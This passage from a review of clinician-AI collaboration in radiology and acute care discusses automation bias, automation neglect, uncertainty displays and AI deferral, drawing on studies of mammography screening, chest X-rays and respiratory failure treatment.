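Weighting can balance only recorded factors, so it cannot account for a radiologist's first impression of an image, if that impression influenced the choice of viewer. The weighting also treated all examinations without a "normal" tag alike, although 3.7% of these triggered the safety net in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. Weighting by reader may have removed some of that difference. PRAIM is strong evidence that screening with these marks can work well in practice, but a trial that assigned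 the viewer at random would give a more reliable estimate of the marks' effect. As with the simulation, Vara funded the study and took part in its design, interpretation and writing.

### When the AI overlooks a cancer

Cancers that the AI misses are rare in screening, so investigators have to collect them on purpose to study how readers respond. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked unaided. Six weeks later, they used commercial software that outlined suspicious regions and scored each out of 100.

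AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports results for 60 cases. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it, even when its prompts were wrong. On the mammograms of 14 healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one of these cases, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when unaided, and only two did with the AI. The AI's prompts on that mammogram had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Such low scores may have reassured readers, in which case they reduced false alarms even though the prompts were wrong.

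Both changes would also appear if readers had recalled fewer women in the second round. The eye-tracking results count against that explanation, because readers' visual search changed only when the AI was wrong (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). But the changes were small. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The AI was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, so the study measures how readers respond to AI errors but not how many cancers a screening programme would miss as a result.

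Looking less at unmarked areas can be useful when the marks are right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The paper calls this a more efficient search. Looking less at unmarked areas would be dangerous if the AI had left the cancer unmarked.

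Neither experiment suggests that AI support saves much reading time. *Sharper Screening* reports that reading times in the 2025 study averaged 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the study by Taib and colleagues, median times rose from 25 seconds for cases with no prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more, though cases with many prompts may also be harder to read.

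In everyday practice, radiologists also seem to trust an AI's negative results more than its positive ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists using software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, accepted negative results more readily. But follow-up imaging was more likely to confirm their decision when they overruled a negative result than when they overruled a positive one. This suggests that they overrule negative results too rarely, but the difference may also arise because they overrule them only when the clot is obvious.

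### Radiologists given the AI's probabilities

The marks in mammography software mostly indicate suspicion, while a probability also indicates how confident the AI is. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 radiologists used such probabilities. They read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Many read the same X-ray both with and without AI, some of them at least two weeks apart. The study treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

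The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, so they had a lot to gain from it. These were the effects of showing its probabilities:

| Outcome | Effect of showing the AI's probabilities |
|---|---|
| Distance between the radiologist's probability and the AI's | 18.3% smaller |
| Average accuracy | No significant change |
| Reading time | About 4% longer |

Average accuracy did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. AI probabilities also improved accuracy for radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but reduced it for those who had been confident that a finding was absent. By contrast, the clinical history improved accuracy on average, which shows that radiologists can use extra information well.

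An uncertain prediction should be harmless, because a reader who knows what it is worth can give it little weight. To explain why it was harmful, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. In the version that fitted best, and if the AI's probabilities are calibrated,

new log-odds = *b* × (AI's log-odds − log-odds of the base rate) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds)

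Radiologists gave the AI's information much less weight (estimated at *b* = 0.26) than their own (*d* = 0.88). The paper calls this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

Underweighting alone cannot make anyone worse off, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, only too little. The harm comes from also treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray. Suppose that 20% of patients have a finding, a radiologist puts its probability at 10% and the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's figure is above the base rate, so the formula raises the radiologist's estimate to about 16%. But the AI may have reacted to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already seen and judged harmless. Counting the shadow again would then move the estimate in the wrong direction. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's probability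 was between 20% and 60%, although the best use of both sources would on average have lowered them.

If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, a hospital would do best to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give radiologists the rest along with the AI's output. Given how radiologists actually behaved, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This conclusion is based on the measured decisions, not the model of beliefs, so it would still hold if the mistakes had a different explanation.

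This result may not hold for every AI or every reader. The software was an academic model from 2019, and 48% of the radiologists improved with its help. The participants read old cases, although they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally reported the same X-rays.

### Studies of uncertainty displays

A study has to show readers the same prediction with and without an uncertainty display to isolate the display's effect. Agarwal and colleagues compared showing readers AI probabilities with showing them no AI output, so their results combine the effect of the prediction with the effect of its confidence. The prostate contour study isolated the display but did not count the errors readers caught, and the cardiologists who benefited from prediction sets were using a simulated AI.

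*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer et al., 2022) tested how well four radiologists could judge whether 200 suspicious breast lesions were malignant. They were right 75.0% of the time alone, 75.3% after seeing a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and 77.8% after also seeing its prediction and certainty. Because they saw the prediction and certainty together, the study cannot show which of them helped. All four radiologists said that certainty affected their trust, and they reported revising their answers when the certainty reached 70% to 80% and the heatmap looked plausible. These self-reports may not match what led them to revise their answers.

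A more recent study added reasons to the uncertainty score. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, based their score on reconstruction error and weighted each feature by its influence on the prediction:

*σ* = Σⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ| × *w*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is one feature of the patient, *x̂*ⱼ is the rebuilt value and *w*ⱼ is that feature's share of influence on the prediction. Each term shows how much one feature contributes to the uncertainty. For a man whom the model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer, the score was 0.916, and 0.48 of that came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist remarked that a yes or no was not enough and that the doctor needed to know how much the man smoked. An explanation of this kind can tell a clinician which question to ask next.

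Wang and colleagues tested the explanations on five medical experts, who judged nine images of blood cells. The experts saw the model's prediction and uncertainty score and said how much they agreed. They then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty and said whether their confidence in the prediction had changed.

The experts saw the uncertainty scores but still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. No group worked without the scores, so it is unclear whether they lowered or raised that number. The explanations tended to increase confidence in correct predictions and reduce it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. The effect was mixed when the model was wrong but had a low uncertainty score, which is when experts most need a warning. In four such responses, the experts became more confident in the wrong prediction because the explanation matched their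 own doubts. With three images in each category, the results justify at most a larger trial, which should also measure whether the experts' diagnoses improve.

How software presents its confidence may matter as much as the confidence itself. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which changing the displayed confidence changed people's judgements. It proposes that a system should learn from past cases both what to show and when to ask a person. The tests used existing or simulated human responses, including radiologists' readings, so nobody has yet used the resulting displays to make a diagnosis.

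### Learning what the AI's confidence is worth

Clinicians might learn to adjust for a misleading confidence score if they found out how often the AI was right. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time. Over 20 such cases, it would be right about 15 times, compared with about 18 for a well-calibrated AI at the same confidence. A clinician who learned every outcome could begin to notice the difference, but chance could easily hide it in so few cases.

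Errors on confident negatives are much harder to learn from. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found only 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations. With two readers per examination, at least 70 of the group's 110 radiologists were never one of the two readers for any of these cancers. A radiologist who had seen thousands of correct "normal" tags would have little reason to stay alert for a wrong one. Showing radiologists a collection of the AI's known misses could give them experience with such errors, though none of these studies tested it.

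There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians learn to recalibrate an AI's confidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, found that participants gave the AI too little weight, as the radiologists had. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate, so correcting that belief might help. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI, while experience did not reliably predict who would benefit.

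In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists disagreed with the embolism software much less often as they gained experience with it, and then the rate levelled off. According to the paper, this could reflect either learning or automation bias. To tell them apart, a hospital would need to check whether disagreement had fallen only on scans the software read correctly, or also on those it misread.

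## Why clinicians do worse on deferred cases

Clinicians tend to make more errors on the cases an AI defers than on the rest of their work. The deferred cases may be harder for everyone, or learning that the AI has deferred may change how clinicians judge them. To tell these explanations apart, investigators need to have clinicians judge the same kind of cases in a workflow without AI. If clinicians do just as badly there, the cases are hard, but if they do better, the deferral itself makes their judgments worse.

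Simulated team accuracy accounts for how hard the deferred cases are but not for how clinicians react to a deferral, because it is calculated from decisions they made when no case had been deferred to them.

### Treating respiratory failure with and without AI

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 cases based on real patients. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease), and a patient can have any combination of them. Each case therefore required separate decisions on whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

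Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the investigators randomly assigned clinicians to one of two versions of an AI that scored each cause from 0 to 100. One version showed every prediction to 125 clinicians. The other replaced some predictions with the message "the model defers to you" for 134 clinicians. Before continuing, these 134 clinicians had to pick the correct meaning of the message, which was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should decide for themselves.

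The investigators used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and the AI was right on about 10% of these and 91% of the rest. This let them study clinicians' reactions separately from the AI's ability to detect its own errors. A real system doesn't have the true diagnosis, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

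These are the results for the 28 decisions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

| Outcome | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions clearly did harm. Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments these predictions caused, but none of the extra missed treatments. The drop in accuracy from 62% without AI to 55% with deferral was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was.

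Jabbour and colleagues chose in advance the accuracy of diagnoses, not treatments, as their main outcome. Deferral did better on this measure, with accuracy of 63% without AI, 53% with the prediction shown and 62% with deferral. However, missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with deferral, while false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. Neither change was significant, but together they look more like reluctance to diagnose than loss of skill.

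The clinicians always treated the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to any difference between their results with and without AI. Only the comparison between the two AI groups was randomised.

The study also compared types of clinician, but was too small to test these differences formally. Deferral raised missed treatments by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

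### How much is due to harder cases

Without any AI, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time in cases where the AI was mostly right and 62% of the time in cases where it was mostly wrong. With deferral, their accuracy was 55%. So about 14 points of the 21-point gap between 76% and 55% come from harder decisions. The other 7 may come from the deferral itself, but chance could also explain them.

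Other studies find that people and AI struggle with the same cases. In one, dermatologists did much worse on skin images that every network had misclassified. In another, physicians who rated chest X-rays for lung failure did worse when the AI was unsure.

### Wildlife photographs, where the message helped

In an experiment outside medicine, telling people that a model had deferred a case improved their accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred. The photographs came with one of four messages, which varied in whether they mentioned the deferral and whether they gave the model's prediction.

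| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | About 59% |

The second column is calculated from the averages in the paper. Telling people about the deferral raised their accuracy by about 3 points, and showing them the prediction lowered it by about 2. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew about the deferral expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they did not measure effort or time.

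The investigators chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. When people did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it got right. On the photographs it got wrong, they were right 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This supports the explanation that deferred cases are harder for everyone.

The overlap in errors also explains why showing the prediction did more harm than good. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so few answers could change, and accuracy rose by 5.1 points. When it was wrong, fewer people agreed at first, so more answers could change, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points. A model that is right half the time can therefore lower people's accuracy even if they follow it no more readily when it is wrong than when it is right.

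### Why the two studies may differ

The most important difference may be that the clinicians usually saw a deferral on one cause next to predictions for the others, and had to combine their own judgement with a partial answer. The wildlife task had one question per photograph, so a deferral withheld the model's whole answer.

The baselines also differ. The clinicians made their unaided decisions before they had heard of the AI. The people judging wildlife had already practised with the model, and they saw the photographs without a message mixed in with the others. Their 58.4% may differ from what they would have scored without any AI involved.

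The participants may also have differed in how much harder they could try. A message about the deferral may prompt a casual volunteer to look harder but do little for a clinician who is already concentrating. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey did better when they knew of the deferral, but two people are too few to settle the question. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their results would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

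The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes 2023 research outside medicine by Hemmer and colleagues, in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Receiving suitable cases may therefore help people even if they aren't told about the deferral.

### The effect on an estimate of team accuracy

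Suppose an AI keeps 70% of decisions, is right on 90% of those and defers the rest. It contributes 63 correct decisions out of every 100. The team's accuracy then depends on what a hospital assumes about its clinicians:

| Assumption about the deferred decisions | Clinicians' accuracy | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No harder than average | 73% | 84.9% |
| Harder, but clinicians decide as they would without AI | 62% | 81.6% |
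| Harder, and clinicians react to the deferral | 55% | 79.5% |

The 73% is roughly what the clinicians in the respiratory study scored without AI over all 135 decisions. Using an overall average like this is the larger mistake, and looking up clinicians' past decisions on the deferred cases avoids it. The last 2.1 points can only be measured in a study where clinicians know about the deferral.

A difference of that size could reverse a decision to use deferral. If the AI would have been right on 58% of the decisions it deferred, its accuracy would be 80.4% if it answered everything. Deferral would appear better in a simulation, with 81.6% accuracy, but the real team would reach only 79.5%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

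The team's accuracy also doesn't show the change in the kind of error. Suppose 300 of 1,000 decisions are deferred and half of those patients need the treatment. At the rates in the study, clinicians would miss about 63 needed treatments instead of 47. Jabbour and colleagues note that for respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

### Do clinicians read a deferral as a negative?

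Clinicians might take a missing pneumonia prediction as a sign that the AI found no pneumonia. This would explain why missed treatments rose while unneeded treatments stayed at the baseline rate. The clinicians had all passed a test on what the message meant, but they may not have applied that knowledge to every patient.

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments in which a total of 152 people without medical training each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated aid identified 20 of the cancers and missed the other 10. When the aid found no cancer, it showed nothing in two of the experiments and "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two.

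People missed more cancers overall when the aid labeled every mammogram than when it marked only the positives. The gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was also larger, so an explicit negative misled people more than silence did. The evidence on silence alone is mixed, because in one of the two experiments with silent negatives, people missed fewer of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result.

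When this aid was silent, it had found nothing, whereas an AI that defers a case gives no prediction. The experiments therefore show how people respond to weak and strong negative results, but not whether clinicians mistake a deferral for a negative result. The respiratory study could have tested this by asking clinicians, after each deferral, what they thought the AI had predicted.

### Does the display draw attention away?

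Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that diagnoses with a prediction on the screen come to mind more easily than those without one. If the AI predicts heart failure and defers on pneumonia, the clinician may settle on heart failure and stop looking for a second cause.

Marks on images can have a similar effect. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes how a cue can make people search one area first and search the others less. In one of its experiments, people who saw an incorrect cue were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass, so the cue affected how they judged what they found as well as how they searched.

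This explanation fits the difference between the two deferral studies, because the people judging wildlife had no other predictions to distract them. But it has not been tested. A test would compare withholding only the unreliable prediction with withholding all three predictions for the same patient. If the visible predictions cause the problem, clinicians should miss fewer treatments when they see none.

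### Does a different mix of disease change the reading?

Deferral can also change how common disease is among the cases that clinicians read. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral rules on chest X-rays. A pneumothorax was present in 3.2% of the training images. When the rules deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If the condition was as rare in the test images as in the training images, it would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred ones.

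Radiologists respond strongly to large changes of this kind. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists reread 758 mammograms from routine Swedish screening. Half were from women who had cancer or developed it within two years, but the radiologists did not know the proportion.

| | Routine screening | Enriched set, no AI | Enriched set, with AI |
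|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged as abnormal by either reader | 34% | 59% | 46% |
| Sensitivity after discussion | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity after discussion | 98% | 67% | 86% |

Without AI, the readers of the enriched set flagged 77 more cancers and 109 more healthy women than the original readers had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold for flagging without realising it. The results may also have differed because the original readers were different radiologists, could see earlier images and the women's reported symptoms, and were making decisions that affected real patients.

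Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar effect within one hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27% in that session, a difference that could be due to chance. Here too, the second reading took place in a laboratory, but the investigators doubted that radiologists would be more motivated there than with apparently real patients.

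These studies used sets where half the cases had cancer, far more than most deferral systems would produce. Even in the simulation where an AI dismissed three quarters of the mammograms, only about 2% of those left for radiologists showed cancer. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1% in their own study and thought this was unlikely to affect readers. The effect on a typical deferred list may therefore be small.

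A change in the mix of cases can also have the opposite effect. In a second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 laypeople sort 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Accuracy on the smooth galaxies was 79% when they made up a tenth of the photographs, 72% when they made up half and 62% when they made up nine tenths. Accuracy on the non-smooth galaxies also fell as they became more common.

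In an exploratory analysis of the uneven sets, laypeople were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of the same one, as if they thought a change was overdue. They had no reason to expect one type of galaxy to be rare, whereas screening radiologists know that cancer is rare. This may be why the radiologists began to call more cases abnormal while the laypeople went against the pattern.

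The mix of disease probably doesn't explain the missed treatments in the respiratory study. Each clinician treated only three patients with a deferral, too few to learn how common a condition was among them. Radiologists who do notice that disease is more common also tend to miss less of it. The other two causes remain possible, but no one has tested either directly with clinicians.

### Remedies and their evidence

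The simplest remedy is to show the deferral but hide the prediction, which gave the best accuracy on the wildlife photographs. The respiratory study did this, with a plain message and a compulsory test of understanding, and clinicians still missed more treatments. A more direct message, such as "Pneumonia not assessed: please check for it", might discourage them from reading the deferral as a negative result, but neither study compared wordings.

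For cases that the AI does answer, the mammogram experiments support labeling only the suspicious images. People missed the fewest cancers when the aid displayed "Cancer Present" on those images and nothing on the others. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that design in clinics. Their experiments used untrained readers and a cancer rate of 10%, so the design may work differently in screening.

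When an AI makes several predictions for one patient, software could withhold all of them if the AI defers on any. This would remove the distraction of a partial answer, but clinicians would lose the benefit of the correct predictions. In the respiratory study, those predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 76% to between 81% and 83% on the decisions where the AI was mostly right. Brown and colleagues, who simulated hiding poor predictions in emergency care, call for research on how the display of a withheld prediction affects clinicians' trust.

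Training may help, but the evidence is indirect. Clinicians who had used decision support before showed little increase in missed treatments, though the groups differed in other ways. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier work in which people relied less on an aid after learning that it was more fallible. Instructions may also need more preparation than a single question. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of their instructions on 360 people until most understood why the AI sometimes gave no advice.

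Their main experiment found that abstaining also changes how people treat the advice they do get. It gave 455 people eight financial decisions. For some of them, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six. On the last two decisions, everyone received good advice:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (top 30%) | 38.2% accepted the advice | 53.3% accepted |
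| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

If clinicians respond like the self-rated experts, deferral could make them more willing to accept predictions on other cases, whether correct or wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues did not test the effect on wrong predictions, because all the advice in their experiment was correct.

The effect of low disease prevalence on readers is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only adding short bursts of trials with feedback and many targets increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also calls the effect particularly stubborn.

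When a list contains unusually many cancers, AI support can counter the rise in false alarms. In the Swedish study, radiologists with AI support recalled 71 fewer healthy women but also missed 23 more cancers. They always did the AI-supported reading second, so practice may have contributed to these changes. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling clinicians that the mix of deferred cases may be unusual, or making the deferral rule account for the expected change in human accuracy, but they tested neither approach.

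Evans and colleagues propose inserting cases with known outcomes into ordinary work as a routine quality check. A hospital can adapt this method to measure the effect of whichever remedy it chooses. Some of the inserted cases could carry a deferral message and others none. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed disease from 31% to 42% would require roughly 300 diseased cases with the message and 300 without, so most hospitals would have to pool their results.
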